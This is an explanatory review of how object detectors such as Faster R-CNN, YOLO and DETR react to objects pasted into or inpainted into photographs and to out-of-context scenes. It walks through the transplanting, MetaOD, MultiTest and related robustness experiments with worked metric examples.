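# Robustness of object detectors to inserted or removed objects and to out-of-context scenes

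## What an object detector does and how surroundings can affect it

An object detector is a program that draws boxes around the things in a photograph and names them. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted a cut-out elephant into a photograph of a living room. One of the best detectors of the time missed the elephant in several positions, and it also relabeled other objects in the room or no longer detected them.

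Some of the affected objects did not overlap the elephant, so their own pixels had not changed. Training is a plausible cause. Most detectors learn from photographs like those in COCO (Common Objects in Context), a dataset with 80 object classes, where toasters stand on kitchen counters and boats float on water. A detector that treats the counter as partial evidence for a toaster will do well on these pictures. An object's context is everything in the image other than the object itself, including the background, the other objects, the object's position and scale, and the lighting. Experiments can test how much detectors depend on context and whether they represent a whole scene or a set of separate objects. Understanding these experiments requires some idea of what a detector outputs and how researchers score it.

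### From a photograph to a list of boxes

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of objects, each with a box (four coordinates), a class name and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For a photograph of a kitchen counter, for example, it might list a microwave, a toaster, two cups and a jar.

| Box | Class name | Confidence | What is really there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | microwave | 0.95 | the microwave |
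| 2 | cup | 0.90 | the first cup |
| 3 | toaster | 0.80 | the toaster |
| 4 | toaster | 0.70 | the same toaster |
| 5 | cup | 0.60 | the jar |
| 6 | cup | 0.40 | the second cup |

Researchers judge a detector's box by comparing it with one that a person drew. They compute intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box around the toaster is 100 pixels square and the detector's box 3 is the same size but 20 pixels too far right, the two share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Box 3 counts as correct under the common cutoff of 0.5 but as an error under a cutoff of 0.75.

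Box 4 is a duplicate, and many detectors remove duplicates with a step called non-maximum suppression. In the plain version, described by Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, a box is rejected if its IoU with an already selected, higher-scoring box of the same class exceeds a threshold. If box 4 lies another 10 pixels to the right of box 3, their IoU is 0.82, and box 4 is removed. Whether a box is kept therefore depends on other boxes. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that if a pasted object covers part of the toaster and box 3 disappears, box 4 may be kept instead, and a chain of such changes could reach objects far from the pasted one. When suppression runs separately for each class, the newly kept box has the same class as the one that disappeared, so the chain explains shifted and extra boxes better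 than it explains a chair becoming a couch.

The user then discards boxes whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, all the remaining boxes in the kitchen are kept. At 0.5, the second cup's box is discarded and the cup becomes a false negative, an object that is present but that the detector does not report. A threshold can also make a small change look large. If a cup's confidence falls from 0.51 to 0.49, its box disappears even though the numbers inside the network hardly changed.

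Average precision (AP) summarises performance across confidence thresholds. Of the three cup boxes, box 2 has the highest confidence and is correct, so after it precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) is 1 and recall (the share of real cups found) is one half. The next box, on the jar, is wrong and lowers precision to one half. The last box finds the second cup, which raises recall to 1 and precision to two thirds. The AP for cups is the average of the precision at the two correct boxes, 0.83. A real test ranks boxes pooled from thousands of photographs, then averages AP over classes to get mean average precision (mAP). COCO's version also averages over ten IoU cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.95, and papers often call the result simply "AP".

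Because AP depends on ranking, it can stay the same when detections change in ways a user would notice. Suppose some change to the kitchen halves all three cup scores, to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20. Their order is the same, so AP is still 0.83, but at a threshold of 0.25 the detector no longer reports the second cup. Using *ContextShift*, a benchmark that moves COCO objects and changes their backgrounds, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) found that AP can hide a large rise in false negatives. They therefore count false negatives, false positives and total predictions separately, at a fixed threshold of 0.25.

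AP on COCO has risen from 43, for the strongest detector that Rosenfeld and colleagues tested, to the 59.4 that *GTR* (2026) reports for a detector fast enough for live video. It is less clear what this rise means for scenes such as an elephant in a living room. The COCO test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs and are composed in similar ways, so the score does not penalize a detector for relying on those patterns. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stranger Things* that this is true of recognition models generally, and that the failures show up only when objects appear away from the things they are usually seen with.

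### Where outside pixels can reach a box

An object detector uses a neural network to turn a photograph into a list of boxes, and designs differ in how much of the photograph can influence each box. *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2022) groups detectors by whether they crop the image, crop the network's internal features, or don't crop at all.

Girshick and colleagues' detector, R-CNN, processes cropped regions of the image. A separate algorithm proposes around 2,000 regions, the program stretches each one to 227 by 227 pixels, and a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across its input) computes features from that crop alone. Kayhan and van Gemert's label for this design, "no context", is nearly right, but the original R-CNN kept a 16-pixel border of surroundings inside each stretched crop, so about a quarter of the network's input came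 from outside the proposed box. In a pilot test, stretched crops with this border beat the alternatives by 3 to 5 mAP points. The box itself can also contain background, such as whatever is visible between the legs of a chair.

Running a network 2,000 times per photograph is slow. *Fast R-CNN* (2015) instead runs the network once on the whole image to produce a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that describes what is where, and then cuts the regions out of the grid. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), the network also proposes the regions. Each cell of the grid summarises a wide patch of the image, called its receptive field, so a region cut from the grid still contains information about its surroundings. For the small windows from which Faster R-CNN makes its proposals, Ren and colleagues give receptive fields of 171 and 228 pixels, depending on the underlying network.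 A 228-pixel window centred on the edge of the toaster includes pixels up to 114 beyond that edge. Kayhan and van Gemert call this partial context. The kettle next to the toaster can therefore affect the toaster's features, but a lamp on the far side of a large photograph can't, at least with networks of this size. Deeper networks have larger receptive fields.

Single-stage detectors predict boxes from the whole image without cropping it. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first YOLO, in which one network divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and the cell that contains an object's centre predicts its box. The last layers connect every position to every output, so any pixel can affect any box. YOLO made fewer than half as many background errors (patches of wall or grass reported as objects) as Fast R-CNN, which Redmon and colleagues attributed to the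 larger context. They also noted that YOLO struggled with objects in new or unusual configurations. YOLO's confidence score is trained to match the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by the IoU between the box and the true one, so a drop in confidence can mean weaker evidence for an object or a less accurate box.

The detection transformer, DETR, gives surroundings another way to affect a detection. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) pass an ordinary feature map through an encoder, in which every position draws on every other position. A decoder then fills a fixed number of slots, 100 in their model, each with either one detection or "no object". The slots start from learned vectors called object queries, which exchange information with the encoded image and with each other. This lets one slot inhibit another that would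 otherwise detect the same object. Training matches slots to true objects one to one, so DETR needs no non-maximum suppression, and adding it after the last layers lowered AP slightly. A distant object can thus influence a box through the image features or through the slot that detects it.

Removing DETR's encoder, which does the long-range mixing, lowered AP by 3.9 points overall and by 6.0 on large objects. Carion and colleagues suspect that the encoder mainly helps separate objects from one another, which differs from using a sofa as evidence for a television. They also saw that the decoder's attention was fairly local, mostly on extremities such as heads and legs. The survey *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026) describes a later version, Deformable DETR, as attending only to a sparse set of points around each target, mainly so that training converges faster. YOLO detectors have meanwhile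 adopted ideas from DETR. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give their detector two output stages. The optional stage uses non-maximum suppression and tends to be slightly more accurate, while the default stage doesn't need it, so suppression chains cannot explain odd behaviour in the default stage.

Open-vocabulary detectors look for the classes named in a text prompt instead of a fixed list. A text encoder turns "toaster" into a vector, the detector computes a vector for each candidate location, and the similarity of the two gives the class score. Context can affect detection in the same ways as in the underlying detector. Designs differ in whether the prompt can also change the image features. In SAM3, the segmentation model that *Detect Anything in Real Time* (2026) converts into a detector, the main image network computes its features without using the prompt,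 so the program can compute them once and reuse them for all 80 COCO classes. Grounding DINO fuses text and image tightly, so the words in the prompt can alter the image features. Experiments with such a model have to hold the prompt fixed as well as the picture.

YOLO and DETR are both built in a way that allows the lamp to affect the toaster's box. Whether and how it does depends on training, and can be determined only by measurement. Kayhan and van Gemert made some such measurements.

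### Kinds of context

"Context" covers several things that an experimenter may want to study separately. In *Context in object detection*, a review of more than 265 publications, Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025) return to five relations that the psychologist Irving Biederman and colleagues proposed in 1982. Objects appear in some scenes more than others (probability), have usual places within a scene (position), hide what is behind them (interposition), rest on surfaces (support), and have a limited range of sizes relative to other things (familiar size). Later authors mostly kept probability, position and size.

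For experiments on detectors, it helps to split probability into the background scene, such as a kitchen's tiled wall and counter, and the co-occurring objects, such as the microwave and cups. An experimenter can replace the wall but keep the microwave, or remove the microwave but keep the wall, and a detector may not react to both changes in the same way. Position and scale bring the kinds of context to four. A toaster belongs on the counter, not on the ceiling, and it should be smaller than the refrigerator.

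In ordinary photographs the four occur together. An elephant pasted into a living room is in the wrong scene, among the wrong objects and probably the wrong size next to the sofa, and it may hang in the air, depending on where the experimenter puts it. If a detector fails on that image, we can't tell which of these caused the failure. Zlotnikov and colleagues try to separate them by shifting, resizing or rotating a single object within its own photograph and, in other tests, by keeping the objects and replacing the background. The separation is imperfect because a shrunken object has fewer pixels to recognise it by as well as an unusual size for its surroundings, and a rotated object looks different against any background.

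Compositional brittleness is failure on a new combination of objects and scenes that the model handles well separately. A detector that misses elephants even on the savannah is bad at detecting elephants in general, which is a different problem. Not every new combination causes failure. No COCO training photograph contains more than 13 giraffes, yet DETR found all 24 in a synthetic picture made by Carion and colleagues. That was only one picture, and giraffes commonly appear together, so the result is better evidence about unusual numbers of objects than about unusual scenes.

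### Scoring how usual a pair is

To compare typical and atypical company, researchers need a number for "typical". Raw counts will not do, because people appear in a large share of all photographs and toasters in very few. The common choice is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(a, b) = log[ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ] / ( −log p(a,b) )

Here p(a) is the share of images that contain class a, and p(a,b) is the share that contain both a and b. The numerator compares how often the two classes appear together with how often they would if they were independent. It is zero at chance level, positive above it and negative below. The denominator is the largest value the numerator can reach for a given p(a,b), which happens when neither class appears without the other, so the score cannot exceed 1. The score approaches −1 as p(a,b) approaches 0.

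In an invented set of 100,000 images, toasters appear in 200, microwaves in 1,500, and both in 100. By chance alone, the two would appear together in 3 images (0.002 × 0.015 × 100,000), so the observed rate is about 33 times higher than expected. The score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 3.51, divided by −log 0.001, which is 6.91. This gives about 0.51. Cars appear in 12,000 of the images, and 5 of those also contain a toaster, whereas 24 would be expected by chance. The logarithm of 5/24 is −1.57, and dividing it by −log 0.00005, which is 9.90, gives a score of about −0.16.

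Negative scores need careful interpretation for a class as rare as toaster, because a few photographs can change them. Toaster and car share 5 images. If they shared 10, they would score about −0.10, and if they shared only one, about −0.28. This is the lowest score the pair can have, because with no shared images the formula requires the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Gairola and colleagues, who computed the scores for all pairs of COCO's 80 classes over 117,266 training images, put pairs that never occur together, such as toaster and giraffe, in a separate group.

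Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) in this form is calculated from counts of whole images, so a toaster and a microwave at opposite edges of an image count the same as two that touch. It measures co-occurrence and ignores position and scale. Gairola and colleagues use it to divide test photographs into those where an object appears with typical objects and those where it appears with atypical ones. The typicality gap is the difference between a model's scores on the two sets.

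The same formula works for objects and scenes. Zlotnikov and colleagues score COCO classes against the scene categories of Places365, a collection of photographs of places. They get their counts by running an open-vocabulary detector over the collection. This is practical, but if the detector tends to miss toasters on beaches, the pair will look rarer than it is. Still, the scores correlate fairly well (0.68 to 0.78) with estimates from the five detectors they later tested.

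### Three hypotheses about what goes on inside

Suppose an experimenter adds or removes one object in the kitchen photograph and changes nothing else. The expected effect on the other boxes depends on how the detector works, and there are three broad possibilities.

Under the separate-objects hypothesis, the detector bases each box only on the pixels of the object inside it. Pasting a dog onto the kitchen floor would therefore add one box, and removing the microwave would take one away. All other labels, boxes and scores would stay the same, except where the dog covers part of another object. The detector would also give the dog as high a score in the kitchen as in a park.

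The whole-scene hypothesis holds that the detector represents how the parts of a scene fit together, so changing one part can alter how it interprets any other, however far away. The effect should depend on how the objects are related in meaning. Removing a microwave should impair detection of a toaster more than removing a cardboard box of the same size from the same spot, because only the microwave makes a toaster more likely.

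Under the mixed-features hypothesis, the numbers that the network uses to identify the cup are also affected by the cup's surroundings, even when those surroundings don't help identify it. The effect of an inserted object then depends on distance and overlap. A dog disturbs the objects it touches, disturbs their neighbours less, and has no effect on objects whose receptive fields it does not enter. Rosenfeld and colleagues tentatively favour this explanation. They call the effect feature interference and think it is perhaps the root cause of most of what they saw, with the apparent effects of occlusion and context as special cases.

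The most informative experiments vary distance while holding the kind of object fixed, or vary the kind of object while holding distance fixed. Their results can still mislead. A suppression chain can carry a local disturbance across the image and make it look like a whole-scene effect. In DETR, every position draws on every other, so mixing need not fade with distance, and an effect far from the edited object does not by itself show that the detector represents the scene. An unchanged list of labels is only weak evidence that the detector treats objects separately, because scores may have shifted without crossing the threshold. Different hypotheses can also be true of different cases. For example, a detector might plausibly judge a large, sharp elephant mostly by the elephant itself and a blurred cup mostly by the kitchen around it.

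## Pasting objects into photographs

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the effect of position by pasting one object at many places in one photograph, a procedure they call transplanting. They picked two images at random from COCO's 2017 validation set, cut an object out of the second along the outline that COCO supplies (its mask), and pasted it into the first. They moved the object across the picture in steps of 10 pixels, keeping it fully inside the frame, and made a test image at each position. A 200 × 200 pixel object in a 640 × 480 photograph gives 45 × 29 = 1,305 test images. They discarded pairs in which the object was too large to move much or too small to identify without its surroundings.

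Rosenfeld and colleagues tested five detectors from the TensorFlow Object Detection API, all already trained on COCO. The weakest, a light single-stage model called SSD MobileNet, had a COCO mAP of 21. Two versions of Mask R-CNN, which is Faster R-CNN with an extra output that outlines each object, had 33 and 36. Two versions of Faster R-CNN itself had 37 and 43. The version with 43 took 1.83 seconds per image on a Titan X graphics card, about three times as long as the version with 37. Most of the examples they discuss come from this slower, more accurate detector, so the failures can't be explained by a weak model.

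### Unstable detections, wrong labels and distant changes

Detection of the elephant was unstable as it moved through the living room. The strongest detector returned no box for it in five of the printed positions, and its confidence could change sharply between positions. In one position the elephant was labeled "chair". Detections of other objects changed too. The cup went undetected in two of the printed images and the book in five, and in one image a chair's label changed to "couch".

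Rosenfeld and colleagues concede that an elephant in a living room may seem contrived, so they also tried randomly chosen pairs. In one, they pasted a keyboard into a picture of hot dogs on a table. Before this, the strongest detector reported the hot dogs and the table at a confidence threshold of 0.5. With the keyboard in one position, it detected the keyboard with high confidence but labeled a partly covered hot dog as both a sandwich and a doughnut, and the visible part of a small sign as a book. With the keyboard in another position, it labeled the area below the table as a couch and a partly covered sign-holder as a chair. In the last position shown, it labeled the left hot dog as a teddy bear.

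These are not typical results. For each pair, the team sorted the test images by the number of class names that appeared after the paste but not before, and printed images in which new names turned up. The pairs were random but the printed positions were not. The pictures prove that a strong detector makes such errors, but they can't show how often. Several of the errors also concern objects that the keyboard partly covered, and a half-hidden hot dog is harder to recognise in any setting. (Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the detectors coped quite well with partial covering in many of their examples.)

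In a side experiment, the team uploaded a couple of the composites to Google's Vision service, which also reads text. The service read a sign as "dog bi" with the keyboard in one place and as "La Cop" with the keyboard in another. The keyboard was far from the sign in both pictures, although two pictures are only anecdotal evidence.

It may be unfair to expect a network to handle two classes it has never seen together, but Rosenfeld and colleagues reply that no one should have to collect training images of all 3,160 pairs of COCO's 80 classes. They also avoided this problem by copying an object to another place in the same photograph. The copy then comes from the same camera, has similar lighting and appears with objects it was already photographed with. Labels still changed in the four randomly picked photographs they show. A cow's foot was labelled a remote control when it was near a television.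 The lower part of a plant was labelled a handbag or a cup when the plant was partly hidden and a person's hand was nearby.

The effect therefore does not require objects that rarely appear together. Four pictures are weak evidence that context caused the wrong labels, although remote controls do belong near televisions and cups near hands. Like the elephant, the copy has cut edges and can cover other objects, so the test removes only one possible cause.

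### A score for the rest of the picture

To count changes, Rosenfeld and colleagues compare the list of boxes for the original photograph, D₀, with the list for the modified one, D. They pair boxes one to one, only within the same class, and choose the pairing with the largest total IoU. The score is

S = (sum of the IoUs of the paired boxes) / max(|D| − 1, |D₀|)

where |D| and |D₀| are the numbers of boxes in the two lists. The "− 1" allows for the box of the pasted object. Because the formula divides by the larger count, both lost boxes and extra boxes lower the score, and S = 1 means that nothing else in the picture changed.

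Suppose the detector originally finds a cup, a book, a television and a chair. After the paste it returns five boxes, one of them for the elephant. The cup, book and television match their old boxes with IoUs of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8, but the detector now labels the chair a couch, so that box has no match. The IoUs sum to 2.7, the larger count is max(5 − 1, 4) = 4, and S = 2.7/4 = 0.675.

The score ignores whether the detector found the elephant. If the elephant has no box and the other four are unchanged, S is still 1. S also stays at 1 when the detector misses the elephant but reports one spurious object elsewhere, because the subtraction counts the spurious box as the elephant's. Losing a box lowers S more when there are fewer boxes, to 0.9 if there were ten and to 0 if there was only one.

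For 29 images, the team moved the object in steps of 5 pixels, which gives about four times as many positions per image, and measured how often the pasted object affected the detections. They define "affected" in two ways. In the text, a position counts if S falls below a threshold τ. In the caption of the results table, a position counts if any original detection changed, and τ is the smallest IoU at which two boxes of the same class match. The two definitions give different results for the living room. At τ = 0.5, its score of 0.675 makes the position unaffected under the text's definition, but the caption's definition would count it because the chair has no match at any τ. The percentages below follow the text's definition, which is the one that uses the formula.

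| Share of positions affected (%) | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.95 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| All positions, ignoring class names | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original detection | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| Pasted object covers no original detection | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 22.4 |

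At a threshold of 0.5, the pasted object affected 20.6% of all positions but only 4.5% of those where it covered no original detection. Covering therefore accounts for most of the effect. In that 4.5%, the pixels inside every original box were unchanged, so the cause must have been outside the boxes. Ignoring class names (second row) lowers 20.6% to 15.9%, so in about three quarters of the affected positions, boxes disappeared, appeared or moved.

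The results in the right-hand columns are less alarming than they look, because a threshold of 0.99 counts movements that no user would notice. For example, a box 100 pixels wide that shifts sideways by one pixel has an IoU of 0.98 with its original position. A threshold of 0.5 counts only much larger changes, roughly the loss of two boxes in a picture that had four.

The 4.5% figure is uncertain, though. Positions 5 pixels apart produce nearly identical images, so the effective sample size is closer to the 29 original images than to the many thousands of composites. Rosenfeld and colleagues don't report the spread across images, so the average could come from one image affected at every position, another at about a third of them, and the other 27 at none. They also don't name the detector used for the table, and they didn't test a harmless edit for comparison. Azulay and Weiss, whom they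 cite, found that shifting an image slightly could change a network's output dramatically, so some of the 4.5% might appear after almost any change to the picture.

### MetaOD and the rule that nothing else may change

Metamorphic testing is an established software testing technique that compares a program's outputs before and after a known change. It helps when the right output for a given input is hard to determine but testers know how the output should respond to a change. A tester states that expected response as a rule, called a metamorphic relation, and looks for inputs that break it. This lets testers check a detector on thousands of new composites without drawing boxes on them.

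*Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives a loose version of the rule for object detectors, in which adding an object without overlapping or changing the others must increase the number of detections. Wang and Su (2019) used a strict version in MetaOD, the first metamorphic testing system for object detectors. Their version requires the detections in the new image to be equivalent to those in the original, apart from the detection of the inserted object.

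MetaOD extracts objects from photographs with a segmentation network, selects one that suits the background photograph, and inserts it without overlapping the objects already there. It then drops the inserted object's box from the detector's output on the edited photograph and compares the remaining boxes with those detected in the original. Two boxes match if their IoU is at least 0.5. The average precision of the remaining boxes, with the original boxes as ground truth, must be 100%, so the image counts as a failure if even one original box is lost.

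Wang and Su first ran a pilot that compared random insertion with insertion near existing objects, and built MetaOD to do the latter. It moves the new object step by step towards an existing one, looking for a position that breaks the rule. They tested eight detectors. Four came from the TensorFlow library, as Rosenfeld and colleagues' did, and four were commercial services. Of 292,206 synthetic images, 38,345 produced a failure, or 13.1%. The rates for individual detectors ran from 10.5% to 15.6%, a narrow range for eight systems from different makers. (Wang and Su also used failing images to retrain a detector.)

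This 13.1% and the 4.5% from the transplanting study measure different things, even though the new object covered nothing in both experiments. The invented cases in the table show the difference. In each case, the remaining boxes are unchanged unless the table gives other values.

| What happens after the paste | S | Affected at τ = 0.5? | MetaOD's rule | "More detections than before" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
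| Four boxes: one changes class, the others match at 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8; elephant found | 0.675 | no | broken | kept |
| Ten boxes: one disappears; elephant found | 0.9 | no | broken | broken |
| One box: it disappears; elephant found | 0 | yes | broken | broken |
| Four boxes: none changes; elephant missed | 1 | no | kept | broken |

MetaOD counts the first two cases as failures and the transplanting study by Rosenfeld and colleagues does not, which alone would give MetaOD a higher rate on the same images. MetaOD also searches for bad positions near other objects, while the transplanting study uses the whole grid. MetaOD's 13.1% comes from that search, and randomly placed objects would probably cause fewer failures. If the caption's definition of τ were correct, the 4.5% would come from a rule much like MetaOD's, and the difference in positions would have to explain more of the gap.

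### The detector's first answer as the answer key

Both methods treat the detector's output on the original photograph as correct, but it often isn't. In the kitchen from the previous section, the detector reported a jar as a cup. If someone pastes a dog onto the floor and the false cup disappears, the output has improved, yet S falls and MetaOD records a failure. According to *Exploring a Test Data-Driven Method for Selecting and Constraining Metamorphic Relations* (2023), a broken metamorphic relation means that a fault is highly probable, but an unbroken one does not guarantee that the program is free of faults. For example, a detector passes if it misses the same toaster before and after the paste.

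The better objection is that counting lost detections gives the same weight to a cup that scored just above the confidence threshold as to one that scored 0.95. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because some other object will then score just above it.

In *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models*, a study from Kyushu University, Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues removed many of these cases. They multiplied the probability that a detector gave to an object's true class by the IoU of the detector's box with the human-drawn one, and kept only objects scoring above 0.7. This left 183,361 objects from COCO. Their detector was a version of YOLO that also estimates its own uncertainty. For each object, they pasted other objects at five distances, making 100 composites per distance. The distances ranged from far away to the edge of the region that mattered most to the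 detector's decision, which they located with Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heat map of the pixels behind a prediction.

The baseline failure rate was 14.2%, so failures occur even when the detector's first answer is right. This rate is not directly comparable with MetaOD's because it covers one chosen object, whereas MetaOD fails an image if any object changes. Failures became rarer as the object's original score rose, and were close to zero for the best-detected objects. We would expect this pattern if the failures were borderline detections. It suggests that pasting something beside a typical clear, well-framed object is unlikely to change how that object is detected.

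Another result from Wang and colleagues fits less well with the rest. The detector failed more often on objects with more certain detections than on objects with less certain detections and similar scores. They note that the less certain detections came mostly from crowded pictures. An extra object may change a crowded picture less than an empty one, but they did not test this.

Comparing the boxes detected before and after an edit also doesn't show what caused a change. In *Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation* (2026), the researchers ran a fine-tuned Grounding DINO on photographs before and after a generative model added objects. They matched boxes in nearly the same way as MetaOD, by class and an IoU of at least 0.5, but took an unmatched original box as a sign that the generative model had failed to preserve the object. MetaOD would have counted it as a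 detector error. The cause is easier to identify with cut-and-paste, because the pixels outside the pasted outline are exact copies of the original.

### Cut edges and floating cars

An elephant pasted into a photograph has an outline that no camera would produce, because its colours stop abruptly at the edge of the mask. Its lighting comes from another scene, and it may have no shadow. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the pasted object's edges may be unlike any the detector saw in training. *Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction* (2021) argues more generally that if a synthetic image does not look real to a person, a detector's failure on it may not reflect the detector's ability.

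The objection is strongest for the pasted object itself. If the detector misses the elephant, the sharp outline could be the cause, as could the wrong room or the wrong size. Copying an object within one photograph helps only a little, because the copy is also cut out. The objection is weaker for a cup across the room. The cup's own edges are natural, so an artefact at the elephant's outline can affect its detection only if the network carries information from the elephant to the cup. That would still be an effect of distant pixels, but the outline might cause it as easily as the elephant itself.

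A good control would be a pasted patch that has edges but shows no object. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used two kinds of image to test whether edges alone could trigger a detection: street scenes with plain white or grey ovals placed on the road, and failed attempts at generating an object, where the pixels had changed but no object was visible. Neither Rosenfeld and colleagues nor Wang and Su report an equivalent control. Moving an elephant-sized oval over the same grid would show how much of the harm to detection of the cup and the book depends on pasting an animal.

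The alternative is to make the insertion realistic. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MultiTest*, criticise MetaOD because it does not model the scene in 3D and can leave a car hanging in the air. Their program works on street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset with camera images and laser scans. It finds the road surface in the laser scan and places a 3D model of a car on it with a plausible heading. It then renders the car at the right size for its distance, adjusts its colours to the scene, and makes nearer cars hide those behind them.

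They also re-implemented MetaOD and ran it on four driving systems, one of which uses only a camera. Its insertions changed average precision by less than two points in every system. This is compatible with the 13.1% failure rate, because an image counts as a failure if a single car is lost, which barely changes an average over hundreds of cars. The failure rate alone can therefore make the effect on overall accuracy seem larger than it is. Three of the four systems also use the laser scan, which MetaOD does not edit, so they still had an unaltered source of information about the scene.

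MultiTest's insertions lowered average precision by more than MetaOD's did, although they are more realistic. This doesn't rule out cut edges as the main cause of failures, because Gao and colleagues changed several other things at the same time. MultiTest can insert up to three cars, while MetaOD inserts one. The system is also supposed to find the inserted cars, which can hide existing ones, and MultiTest leaves a hidden car out of the count only when more than 90% of it is covered. MultiTest also searches for insertions that raise an error score. With up to ten tries per photograph and one car to insert, the search succeeded for the camera-only detector in 88% of 50 photographs, after 1.45 tries on average. The score can rise when the worst box gets only slightly worse, so the search could succeed without the detector missing any car.

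Their measurements of realism also give little evidence against cut-and-paste. On a standard measure of how far a set of images departs from real ones (lower is better), MetaOD's composites scored 65.6, while MultiTest's scored 86.9 with its usual number of cars and 62.5 with a single car. By this measure, a car cut out of a photograph was almost as realistic as a single rendered car with the right perspective. However, the measure compares overall image statistics, so it may miss a thin line of odd pixels or a car floating slightly above the road.

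### Changes far from the pasted object

The distant changes are the most interesting evidence on whether detectors represent whole scenes, but also the easiest to misread. All five detectors in the transplanting study use non-maximum suppression, so a change could have spread across the picture through a chain of overlapping boxes, each suppressing or releasing the next. Such a chain is less likely to start when the elephant covers no original detection, because no reported object has lost any pixels. A small change in confidence could still start one by reversing the order of two overlapping boxes. Comparing the network's raw boxes before suppression would show whether this happened, but Rosenfeld and colleagues report only the final lists.

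Later work makes it unlikely that suppression is the whole explanation. In *Butterfly Effect Attack*, Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022) added noise only to the right half of street photographs and looked for changes in the detections in the left half. They trained 25 copies each of YOLOv5 and DETR from different random starting points and tested each copy on 16 KITTI images. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most successful of many random attempts, to search for noise that was faint, far from any object and as harmful as possible. Their measure of harm is similar to S but does not penalise extra boxes. It takes each original box's best IoU with a new box of the same class, then averages these values.

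Both kinds of detector changed their output on the untouched side of the image. DETR's output degraded more, even with less noise. DETR doesn't use non-maximum suppression, so a chain of suppressions cannot have caused the effect there. Doan and colleagues suspect that its attention mechanism is responsible.

This shows that pixels on one side of a picture can change boxes on the other in a detector without suppression, but not that they often do. An algorithm had to search for the noise, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues only moved an object along a grid. The noise also has no meaning that could make a bicycle more or less likely, so the result is evidence for mixed features rather than a representation of the scene. Rosenfeld and colleagues also lean toward mixed features as the explanation, partly because surrounding pixels changed a cat's label to zebra in a separate test.

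Another experiment also counts against a strong role for the meaning of neighbouring objects. Nemes and Jordan (2018), in *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories*, masked parts of COCO images to measure how much Faster R-CNN and YOLO relied on which other classes were present. The dependence was usually not strong. Where it existed, it was similar in both detectors, which suggests that some classes are harder for any detector to recognise without the objects that usually appear with them. If the dependence is usually weak, the book's disappearance in the living room may have had little to do with elephants being unusual there. A pasted armchair of the same size might have had the same effect, but none of the published experiments compared the two in the same positions.

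### Detectors since 2019

The headline figures of 20.6%, 4.5% and 13.1% come from older detectors and may not hold for a detector from 2026. Later experiments with pasted objects used detectors that were only a few years newer. The Kyushu group used one based on YOLOv3, a 2018 model, and Gao and colleagues tested a camera-only system from the same year. *ObjTest*, a program that inserts, removes and replaces objects, tests three sizes of YOLOv5 on COCO and two other datasets. None of these experiments repeats the grid of positions on a current transformer or open-vocabulary detector.

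The experiment would be easy to repeat. The masks are public, and a detector fast enough for live video could process 1,305 positions in under a minute. Adding a plain oval and an ordinary piece of furniture as controls would triple the computation but remove most of the ambiguity. There is some reason to expect that an effect would remain, since Gairola and colleagues found in 2026 that current detectors and other recognition models still score 5 to 11 points lower on objects without their typical companions. They used ordinary photographs with no cut edges, so pasting artefacts can't explain the gap, but the result also doesn't show how today's detectors would handle the elephant.

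## Inserting objects with image generators

An image generator can add an elephant to a photo of a living room without the hard outline and mismatched lighting of a pasted one. The usual method is diffusion inpainting, in which the user supplies the photo, a mask over the region to change and a text prompt such as "an elephant", and a neural network fills in the region.

Buburuzan (2025), in *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation*, explains the steps. An encoder first compresses the picture, typically from 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each to a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers per cell, a 48-fold reduction. In training, the program mixes the compressed picture z₀ with random noise ε:

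zₜ = √ᾱₜ z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

As the step number t rises, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so zₜ changes from almost the original picture to almost pure noise. The network receives zₜ, the step number, the unmasked surroundings and the prompt, and learns to predict the noise ε. To add an object, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of about 50 steps. A decoder turns the result back into pixels, and the program copies the masked region into the original photograph, often blending the border softly.

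The surroundings influence every step, so the elephant tends to get the room's lighting, and the carpet continues up to its feet. *ObjectDrop* (2024) goes further with a model trained specifically to add the shadows and reflections that pasted objects lack. In *MObI*, Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured the gain in realism for cars and pedestrians in driving scenes. They calculated a distance between patches around replaced objects and patches of real photographs, where lower is better. The distance was 15.3 for copy-and-paste and 9.0 for their inpainting program.

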